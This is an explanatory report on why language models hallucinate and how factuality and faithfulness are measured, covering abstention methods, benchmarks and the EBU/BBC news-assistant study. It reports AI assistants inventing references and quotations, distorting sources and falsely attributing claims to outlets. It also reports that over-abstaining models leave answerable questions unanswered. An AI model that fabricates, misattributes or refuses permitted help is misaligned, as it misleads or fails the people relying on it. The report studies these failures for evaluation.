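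The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5 per cent of the components they examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Strengthening the answer components had the opposite effect on both rates.

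Even strengthening the abstention components to an extreme degree did not stop all the unsupported answers. The finding is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining", may suggest, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as when a real paper was published.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

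Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a "ground truth function", which gives the correct output for every input. They prove that no language model can learn every function that a computer could calculate, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a proof of this type, which mathematicians call a diagonal argument. Its core is short:

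1. List every possible language model: model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List every possible input in the same way.
3. Define the truth so that the correct output for input 0 differs from model 0's output, the correct output for input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on.
4. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single truth function makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever the model's design or training data.

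The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on government documents. The truth function in the proof is constructed only to make the models on the list fail, and nothing suggests that the contents of law journals follow such a function. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, yet hardly anyone would ever see an error.

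The definition also treats abstention as failure. If the truth function gives a date and the model replies "I don't know", the two differ, so the reply counts as a hallucination. If "I don't know" were always an acceptable output, a program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false.

A weaker claim is much more relevant and hard to dispute. A model that always answers will sometimes be wrong, because some questions have answers that neither its training text nor any available document contains. Kalai and colleagues accept this for base models but reject the conclusion that every system must hallucinate. Their simple counterexample is a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

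Such a program would not fabricate, but it would be almost useless for drafting a policy. The same paper cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

Definitions of truth also differ between theorems in this field. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is true. An official would instead want to know whether a reference is real.

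### What retrieval, reasoning and abstention achieve

Retrieval directly addresses missing facts, because a system that finds a fact in a document does not need to have memorised it. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web, and they gave three different titles, all wrong. A search would probably have found the right one. But if a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain, and ordinary scoring rewards guessing over abstaining.

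Step-by-step reasoning helps when the model has the information but handles it badly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning helps less when the model lacks the information. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models chose a wrong answer 12.8 per cent of the time when they answered directly and 13.1 per cent when they reasoned first.

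Şenol then had each model list the information it needed, rate its confidence in each item and abstain if the average was below 0.9. Kalai and colleagues used a simpler method and had a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Asaria and colleagues trained models to say "I'm not sure" to questions on which the original model had given its own answer a low probability.

| Method and model | Wrong answers | What it cost |
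|---|---|---|
| Answering twice (Gemini 3 Pro) | From about 28% to 9% of questions | Correct answers fell from 71% to 61% of questions |
| Rating its own information (average of eleven models) | From 13.1% to 8.9% of questions | Correct answers fell from 86.9% to about 79% of questions |
| Training to abstain (Llama 3.1 8B) | From 44.5% to 16.4% of answers given | The model answered only 38% of questions |

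Each method made answers more reliable by leaving more questions unanswered, but the methods differed in how many correct answers were lost for each error avoided. Gemini 3 Pro lost about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided, while the models under Şenol's method lost about two for every error. One likely reason is that those models were already right on most of the questions, so they would have answered many of the declined ones correctly.

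A better signal of when an answer is wrong can reduce this drawback. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read the components they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. The program made the right decision 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own tendencies to answer or decline. It also cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. A method that works on one kind of question may still fail on the questions that officials ask. The answer-checker that Terven and colleagues trained failed on its second set of questions.

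None of these methods handles confident errors well. Asaria and colleagues found that their training left such errors in place because it taught the model to keep any answer it had given a high probability. For example, the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains would probably survive this training.

### Blame for a predictable error

Fabrication by a language model is not an accident in the usual sense of something nobody could reasonably have expected or prevented. Researchers expect invented answers when a model is asked for academic work on a narrow topic, even though nobody could have predicted the title of the Burman article. Developers have known this for years, and officials have had ample warning too.

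Developers could also have prevented some of these errors. They decide how readily a model abstains, whether it searches before it answers and which scores they use to choose between versions. A company that prefers a model because it gets a few more questions right, even though it gives several times as many wrong answers, has accepted those extra errors. Benchmark pressure helps explain that decision but does not excuse it, particularly when the company knows how the scoring works.

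However, it would be unfair to blame developers for every fabrication. Some confident errors escape all the methods described here, and a model that abstains too often also does harm. A benefits chatbot that declined a third of the questions it could answer correctly would leave many people without help they were entitled to. How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm each kind of failure does, and a developer who sells one model to everyone cannot know this for every use.

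A ministry knows more about its own documents than the developer does, so it shares responsibility for choosing a suitable system and checking its output. For a reference list, it should prefer a system that readily declines to answer when unsure. A drafter can spend some time finding a missing reference in a library catalogue, but a few invented references led the South African government to withdraw its policy.

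## Factuality: testing answers against the world

Before a ministry can choose a system that declines when unsure, someone has to measure how often each candidate answers, declines and gets things wrong. The simplest tests of factuality, as opposed to faithfulness, use short questions with one right answer, such as the year in which a court decided a case. Even these tests can produce very different error rates for the same system, mostly because testers divide its errors by different totals.

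### A test on 1,000 questions

Suppose that testers want to compare two systems on questions about law and government. They would:

1. choose 1,000 questions, each with a single short answer
2. fix a reference answer to each from an authoritative source, before seeing any output
3. put the same questions to both systems in the same words, having decided whether the systems may search the web and whether to tell them that they may abstain
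4. have a grader mark each reply as correct, wrong or abstained
5. count the marks and compute the rates.

Testers also need a rule for replies that fit none of the three marks. In tests that required an answer, Şenol counted malformed replies as wrong, and Terven and colleagues did the same with replies that were empty or cut off.

System A gets 600 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 100. System B gets 520 right and 80 wrong, and abstains on 400. In the table, C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions.

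| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 60% | 52% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | W/N | 30% | 8% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | W/(C + W) | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Wrong answers among everything not correct | W/(N − C) | 75% | 16.7% |
| Average score, penalty of 1 per error | (C − W)/N | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 per error | (C − 3W)/N | −0.30 | 0.28 |

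"Hallucination rate" can refer to any of the three error rates. Şenol uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would give System A a rate of 30 per cent. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses it for wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, so the same 300 errors would give a rate of 75 per cent. A buyer comparing two developers' figures could easily pick the worse system if the developers define the rate differently.

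A manager can use the share of all questions answered falsely to estimate how many false answers staff will receive. A drafter with an answer on the screen needs the share of attempted answers that are false, because it gives the chance that this answer is false. The share of false answers among all responses that are not correct comes closest to measuring a tendency to guess, since it shows what a system does when it cannot give the right answer. None of these rates measures fabrication in the strict sense, because a grader gives the same mark to an invented name, a repeated myth and a real study with the wrong year.

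System A scores higher on accuracy alone, because accuracy does not penalise wrong guesses. Switching from A to B gives 80 fewer correct answers and 220 fewer wrong ones, so B is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about 36 per cent (80/220) as much harm as a correct answer does good. Even a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence, is probably too low for a government reference list.

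Penalised scores from different papers may also be on different scales. Terven and colleagues give 1 − τ for a correct answer and subtract τ for a wrong one, where τ is the confidence that the user demands. With τ at 0.75, System A scores −0.075 and System B 0.07, a quarter of their scores in the table for a penalty of 3. The order is the same, but anyone who compared the numbers directly would think the systems much closer than they are.

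Some tests also ask a system how confident it is. The Brier score, which Terven and colleagues report, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The Brier score penalises a confident error far more than a doubtful one, while the rates in the table count both errors the same.

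### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport, and about a fifth of them ask for a date. Google made it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting reference answers. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists it as a test of "parametric knowledge", or what a model learned in training and can recall without looking anything up.

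Google scores the benchmark with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. System A would score 63.2 per cent and System B 65.0 per cent, so F1 slightly favours the more cautious system. When Google released the benchmark in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6.

The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently and reports plain accuracy. Its *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the bare questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that declines 82 per cent of questions cannot score above 18 per cent, even if it could have answered more of them correctly.

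In August 2026, Epoch AI therefore began telling models that the exercise was "a guessing game, not a test" and that there was no penalty for being wrong. It chose this wording after trying nine on 12 models. The models it retested had declined to answer an average of 15 per cent of questions, and with the new wording they declined under 1 per cent. Epoch AI retired the earlier scores.

Telling a model to guess is a sensible way to find out how much it knows. But Epoch's current scores do not measure whether a model would admit ignorance in ordinary use, so a ministry could not treat a high score as evidence of caution. The change in refusals also shows that a single instruction can strongly affect how often a model abstains, so an agency should test a system with the instructions its staff will use.

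### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives models nearly the opposite instruction, which is to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The models cannot search the web. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, so they are closer to office work than to sports trivia.

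A program writes the questions from authoritative publications, then revises or discards the poor ones. One draft question was which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law". Many cases have, so the program narrowed the question to the Privy Council case that did so in 2020. It discarded a question about the last-modified date of a software documentation page because the answer depended on one particular source.

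The grader can also mark an answer as partially correct. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. The main score is 100 × (C − W)/N, where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions. It ranges from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds.

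At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Scores have since risen greatly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with a score of 67 and is also the most accurate model, with 79 per cent of its answers correct. The two versions are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for v1.1, partly by removing those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original, so the real improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the rise in scores.

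Fable's result shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. If Fable answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 67, it answered about 12 per cent wrongly, and the other 9 per cent were partial answers or abstentions. The best model on the benchmark therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly one question in eight. The company's hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model did not get right, and by that definition Fable's rate was about 12/21, or 57 per cent.

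On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, with 8 per cent. On the original version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model with extensive knowledge can reach a very low rate by declining questions beyond that knowledge, but so can a model that declines nearly everything, so the rate means little without the accuracy beside it.

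Comparisons over time have the same problem. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because its hallucination rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent while its accuracy had risen by four points. Suppose that accuracy rose from 50 to 54 per cent and that neither model gave partial answers. Wrong answers would have halved as a share of all questions, from 46 to about 23 per cent, but fallen only from 48 to 30 per cent as a share of attempted questions. A drafter would have good reason to trust an answer from the newer model more, but not twice as much.

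This definition of the hallucination rate can lower a model's score when its performance improves. Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate for up to 5. A model with Fable's approximate results on 1,000 questions (790 correct, 120 wrong and 90 declined) would earn 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for not hallucinating, a total of 10.04. If it then answered ten of the declined questions correctly, it would earn 8.00 and 2.00, a total of 10.00. The total would fall because the same 120 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The benchmark's main score does not have this defect and would rise from 67 to 68.

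### The FACTS suite

Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite, released in December 2025, averages a model's scores on four tests: answering factual questions from memory, answering questions with a search tool, describing and interpreting images, and writing answers based on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at launch, 68.8 per cent.

Such an average suits someone choosing a general assistant, but it could rise because of better image recognition alone. A ministry that wants help with references should look at the separate results for memory and search. The test with supplied documents measures faithfulness to those documents rather than factuality.

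### Questions about things that do not exist

When a model gives the wrong year for a real ruling, nobody can tell from the answer whether it invented the year or mixed up two cases. Questions about things that do not exist mostly remove this doubt, because such things have no real date or place for the model to misremember. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 such terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the event "Delta Air train crash". It includes only those that appear nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

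Their main test covered six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, which are small by current standards. They asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose or took place. A grader model then decided whether each reply abstained, and any that did not counted as a hallucination. Across all the questions, the hallucination rate was 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9 per cent for Mistral 7B, 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

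On average, the six models treated an invented thing as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. The gap is not limited to small models. On a subset of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 6.3 per cent of the questions about existence and 41.6 per cent of those about meaning. An official who asks a chatbot what Burman and Sewpersadh concluded implies that their article is real. Asking first whether the article exists would make a truthful reply more likely, but looking in the journal is much more reliable.

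A program that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect result on this test, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common things that do exist. The three models that abstained most on invented things (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones. Part of their success therefore seems to come from a general tendency to abstain. Most of the models still abstained more often on invented things than on real ones.

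Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented things correlated strongly with abstention on rare real things (0.78) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). The benchmark is therefore a reasonable stand-in for obscure real topics such as South African AI law, for which writing a large set of reliable reference answers would be slow and expensive.

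Some of the counted hallucinations are debatable. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase could work out what it would mean. Jung and Gonen count a reply that openly guesses the meaning from the parts of a term as an abstention, but count a reply that states the same meaning confidently as a hallucination. The confident reply is misleading about whether doctors use the term, but this is a milder fault than inventing the year the condition was discovered. The rates for dates and places are better evidence of fabrication.

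The count also misses some fabrications. The researchers read 64 replies that the grader had classed as abstentions and found false information in 11. Asked about the Delta Air train crash, for example, Mistral's model replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a different accident, with a date and an airport, that the researchers identified as hallucinated. A policy requiring systems to admit uncertainty would not be enough if they still invented facts in the same reply.

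Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly on these terms when they search the web first, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less when terms are rare, when the language isn't English, or when privacy or security rules out searching. The last case is common in government work.

### Long answers

Officials usually ask for briefings and summaries rather than a single fact such as a date. These texts mix many true statements with a few false ones, so marking the whole text correct or wrong loses most of the information. Evaluators usually split the text into small claims and check each one.

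An answer might say, "The South African government published an 86-page draft AI policy on 10 April 2026, and parliament passed it in May." A splitting program might divide this into five claims: that the government published a draft AI policy, that it had 86 pages, that the date was 10 April 2026, that parliament passed it, and that this happened in May. The first three are true, so the sentence scores 60 per cent. If the program kept the statement about parliament whole, there would be four claims and the score would be 75 per cent. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same program did the splitting.

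*FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) established the method of splitting biographies written by language models into single facts, checking each against Wikipedia, and reporting the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT at the time scored 58 per cent. The method works well for people with long Wikipedia entries, but it marks a true fact as unsupported if Wikipedia leaves it out.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, a system that checks claims against web searches instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, searches Google and decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, which suggests that hurried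 human checkers also make mistakes.

Scoring answers by their share of supported claims favours very short ones, since a model can score 100 per cent with one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore combined this share with a measure of how many supported facts the answer gives, up to a number K that a reader is assumed to want. If one answer has 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones, and another has 60 and 30, their combined scores with K set at 64 are 45 and 78 per cent. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains six times as many unsupported claims. With K set at 20, the scores are 89 and 80 per cent and the shorter answer scores higher, so someone checking a government briefing would want a low K.

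Later systems have refined both steps. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, leaving out advice and opinion. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) used a grader with web access and reported in the model's system card both the share of claims that contained an error and the share of answers with at least one major error. The share of answers is usually much higher than the share of claims. If each reference in a list of 67 had a 1 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others, about 49 per cent of such lists would contain at least one invented reference. An agency should therefore ask for the rate per document.

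A long report can score well without anyone checking its facts. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, models produce professional documents from a large set of business files. The graders who apply its checklist see the finished work but not the sources it cites, and they are told to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". The Burman entry would pass because it gives authors, year, volume and page numbers. The benchmark is open about testing other qualities of professional work, but a buyer could easily mistake a good result for evidence of accuracy.

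The company is much stricter in its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a firm that makes AI tools for lawyers. A piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however well it meets the other criteria. This test checks the work against supplied documents, so it measures faithfulness, but the scoring rule would also suit factuality tests for any document that one invention can discredit.

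### Wrong reference answers and leaked questions

A reference answer can be right when testers write it and wrong a year later. If a question written in 2025 asked who led West Midlands Police, the reference answer would be Craig Guildford, who has since left the force. Testers would then mark a system's correct, current answer as wrong. Adding a date to the question prevents this. Disputed facts are harder to handle, because reputable sources give different figures for things like the length of the Nile or the death toll of a war. Testers can accept a range or drop the question, but dropping it makes the test less like officials' work.

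Keeping only difficult questions can increase the share that have wrong reference answers. Suppose testers start with 10,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong reference answer, and keep those that a model appears to get wrong. If the model correctly answers 80 per cent of the 9,900 sound questions, the testers keep the other 1,980. They also keep nearly all of the 100 faulty ones, because even a correct answer to these disagrees with the reference. The share of faulty questions rises from 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both selected questions that were hard for existing models, and both later needed corrections to their questions or reference answers.

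Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. If 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will still be marked wrong on 30. Those 30 could make up a tenth of the 300 errors recorded for System A, but more than a third of the 80 recorded for System B. Before comparing two very accurate systems, testers should have a specialist recheck every answer marked wrong.

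Leaked questions inflate scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have memorised them in training, and its score will then overstate what it knows beyond those questions. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Leaks can also hide a tendency to fabricate, because a model that has memorised an answer does not need to guess.

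One defence is to keep most questions secret. For v1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions that it had published from the first version. It has published some of the new questions and compares results on these with results on the private set. At the launch in October 2026, it reported an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models. Those models had little chance to train on the newly published questions, so the small difference shows that the two sets are about equally difficult. If a later model did much better on the public questions, a leak would be the likely explanation.

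### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader must decide whether differently worded answers, such as "the Privy Council" and "the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council", count as the same. A program that accepts only exact matches with the reference will reject some valid answers, as Terven and colleagues acknowledge of their own test. Most large benchmarks therefore use a language model as the grader, although it also makes mistakes.

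The choice of grader can affect the results. Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most closely with the human grades. Jung and Gonen used a version of the same model as their grader and also tested it, so it graded its own replies. On a sample of 120 replies, the grader agreed with four people at least as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests the grader is generally reliable, but 120 replies spread over many models are too few to rule out a small bias towards its own replies.

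Testers can correct for a grader's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. They need two figures, which they get by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct. If the true error rate is p, the grader will report wrong answers at a rate of:

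observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the errors that the grader catches, and the second is the correct answers that it rejects. Solving for p gives:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 marks 8 per cent of answers as wrong. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 65 are wrong, and the grader marks 52 of these as wrong. It also marks 28 of the 935 correct answers as wrong, so more than a third of the 80 answers it marks as wrong are right.

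The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the testers estimated specificity from 200 correct answers, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.946 and 0.994. The corrected error rate would then lie between about 3.5 and 9.3 per cent, even before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity. When errors are rare, testers should spend most of their checking time on correct answers, because small changes in specificity affect the result most.

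A grader's specificity also limits how low an error rate it can measure. A grader that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct answers will report an error rate of about 3 per cent for a system that makes no errors. It cannot show by itself that a system's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. People would have to recheck every answer it rejected.

### How many answers a test needs

A run of correct answers never proves that a system makes no errors, but it can make a high error rate implausible. Suppose that a system gives a wrong answer 0.1 per cent of the time. The chance that one answer is right is 0.999, and the chance that n independent answers are all right is 0.999ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need a run so long that a system with that rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

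0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05/ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

About 3,000 answers without an error are therefore enough to show that the error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of error-free answers to get the upper limit on the error rate. After 1,000 answers without an error, testers can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Many offices would have time to test only about 100 questions, and even if every answer were correct, they could not rule out an error rate of nearly 3 per cent.

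If testers find one error, they need about 4,750 answers in total to support the same claim. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of wrong answers, they need about 3,750 answers with no errors found. If the grader's specificity is 0.97, it will also reject about 90 of every 3,000 correct answers, and a person will have to confirm that each one is correct before the run can count as error-free.

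The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the questions are a random sample of those the system will face. Both assumptions fail if one question is asked 3,000 times. They also fail if 100 questions are drawn from each of 30 documents, since a system that misunderstands one document may get all 100 of its questions wrong. Public benchmarks are not a random sample of an agency's questions because they are deliberately hard. An error rate of 12 per cent on AA-Omniscience therefore does not mean that 12 per cent of routine answers about benefits will be wrong. An agency that wants a figure for its own work needs to draw the questions from that work, in the proportions in which staff ask them, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

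## Faithfulness: testing answers against their sources

A factuality test needs a reference answer settled in advance. Much of the work officials give an assistant, such as summarising a report or finding research that supports a sentence, has no such answer. The only way to check the result is to open the report or the research. A faithfulness test compares an answer with its source, whether or not the source is right.

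An answer can therefore be faithful to its source and still false. In 2025 journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a CBC article from 2023. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. The example comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of failures compiled by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

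An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Suppose an assistant summarises the gazetted South African draft policy and adds that the minister withdrew it in April 2026. That is true, but the draft predates the withdrawal, so nothing in it supports the sentence. The addition does no harm to a reader who wants the news, but it misleads a lawyer who needs to know what the draft contains.

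### Kinds of distortion

An answer distorts a source if the source is real, the answer purports to report it, and a reader relying on the answer would form a belief about the source that reading the original would correct. The first condition separates distortion from fabrication, and the last excludes harmless rewording. The table divides distortions into five kinds, with examples from the broadcasters' tests.

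| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | The words in quotation marks differ from the speaker's | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war"; he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
| Wrong attribution | The answer credits a real statement to the wrong person or body | ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with his economy minister's praise of a minerals deal |
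| Outdated fact given as current | The answer drops the date that made the statement true | Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006 |
| Opinion given as fact | The answer drops the words that show whose view it is | Copilot presented the White House's account of how it set tariffs as fact, though several economists had refuted it |
| Omission that reverses the meaning | Each detail is correct, but the answer leaves out one that changes what they add up to | ChatGPT wrote that climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024 |

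The last example is the hardest to catch because a checker who looked up each number would find it in the source. But the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would instead calculate 25 out of 219, or 11 per cent, and conclude that climate change seldom matters.

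An AI system can distort a real quotation or fabricate one. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the search chatbot Perplexity distorted a union leader's remark by rewording it but keeping the quotation marks. In the same answer, it apparently fabricated a quotation from a city council spokesperson; the BBC could not find the words anywhere.

Paraphrases are more open to dispute. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this a very relevant nuance. Another editor might well have let it pass, so a distortion rate partly depends on how strict the markers are.

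### The EBU and BBC study

The examples come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

The organisers drew 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" From a longer list, they kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Each question opened with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Some broadcasters added questions about local news.

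In all, 271 journalists from the broadcasters marked 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones, without knowing which assistant had produced which answer. They judged accuracy (with a separate mark for direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which means adding a judgement that the cited source does not contain. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

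An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". For the other criteria, a problem had to materially affect that aspect of the answer, so an answer could have a significant sourcing problem without containing anything false. By these standards, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81 per cent had at least one problem, significant or not.

The table shows what percentage of answers to core questions had significant problems. The EBU's published accuracy figure, 20 per cent, combines facts and quotations, but the two can be separated using the raw counts.

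| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Facts | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Quotations (among answers that contain any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |

Gemini's 76 per cent reflects poor sourcing more than false answers. The EBU counted any answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing problem, and about 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no such link. Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors of the four.

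Gemini also made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54 per cent of its answers. No other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU suspects that this happened because Gemini was told to use a broadcaster's sources, and it named the broadcaster without linking to it. The problem may therefore be less common when people ask Gemini a question without specifying a source. However, an official who asks an assistant to rely on the department's own reports gives it much the same instruction.

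Gemini's results also raise the overall rates. Among the other three assistants, about 18 per cent of answers had a significant sourcing problem and about 34 per cent had a significant problem of any kind.

The share of answers that journalists marked as having a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 per cent between broadcasters. Some of that range may reflect real differences between languages, but the EBU accepts that markers probably applied the scale differently, and it warns against comparing countries. It does not report how often two journalists agreed on the same answer. Project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist had recorded, which works better for removing false alarms than for finding problems the journalist had missed.

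The markers also had an interest in the outcome. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce the law against AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevents bias against any one of them, but markers could still be too harsh on all of them. However, the EBU printed dozens of answers with the journalists' objections beside them, and most of the objections are easy to confirm.

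### Change since the first BBC test

The BBC had run a similar test alone, on answers it collected in December 2024. Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its figures are comparable. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent (of 362 answers) to 37 per cent (of 237).

A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but two differences between the rounds affect the comparison. The first round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. In the second round, the organisers also had to set the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That would make the improvement look larger than it was.

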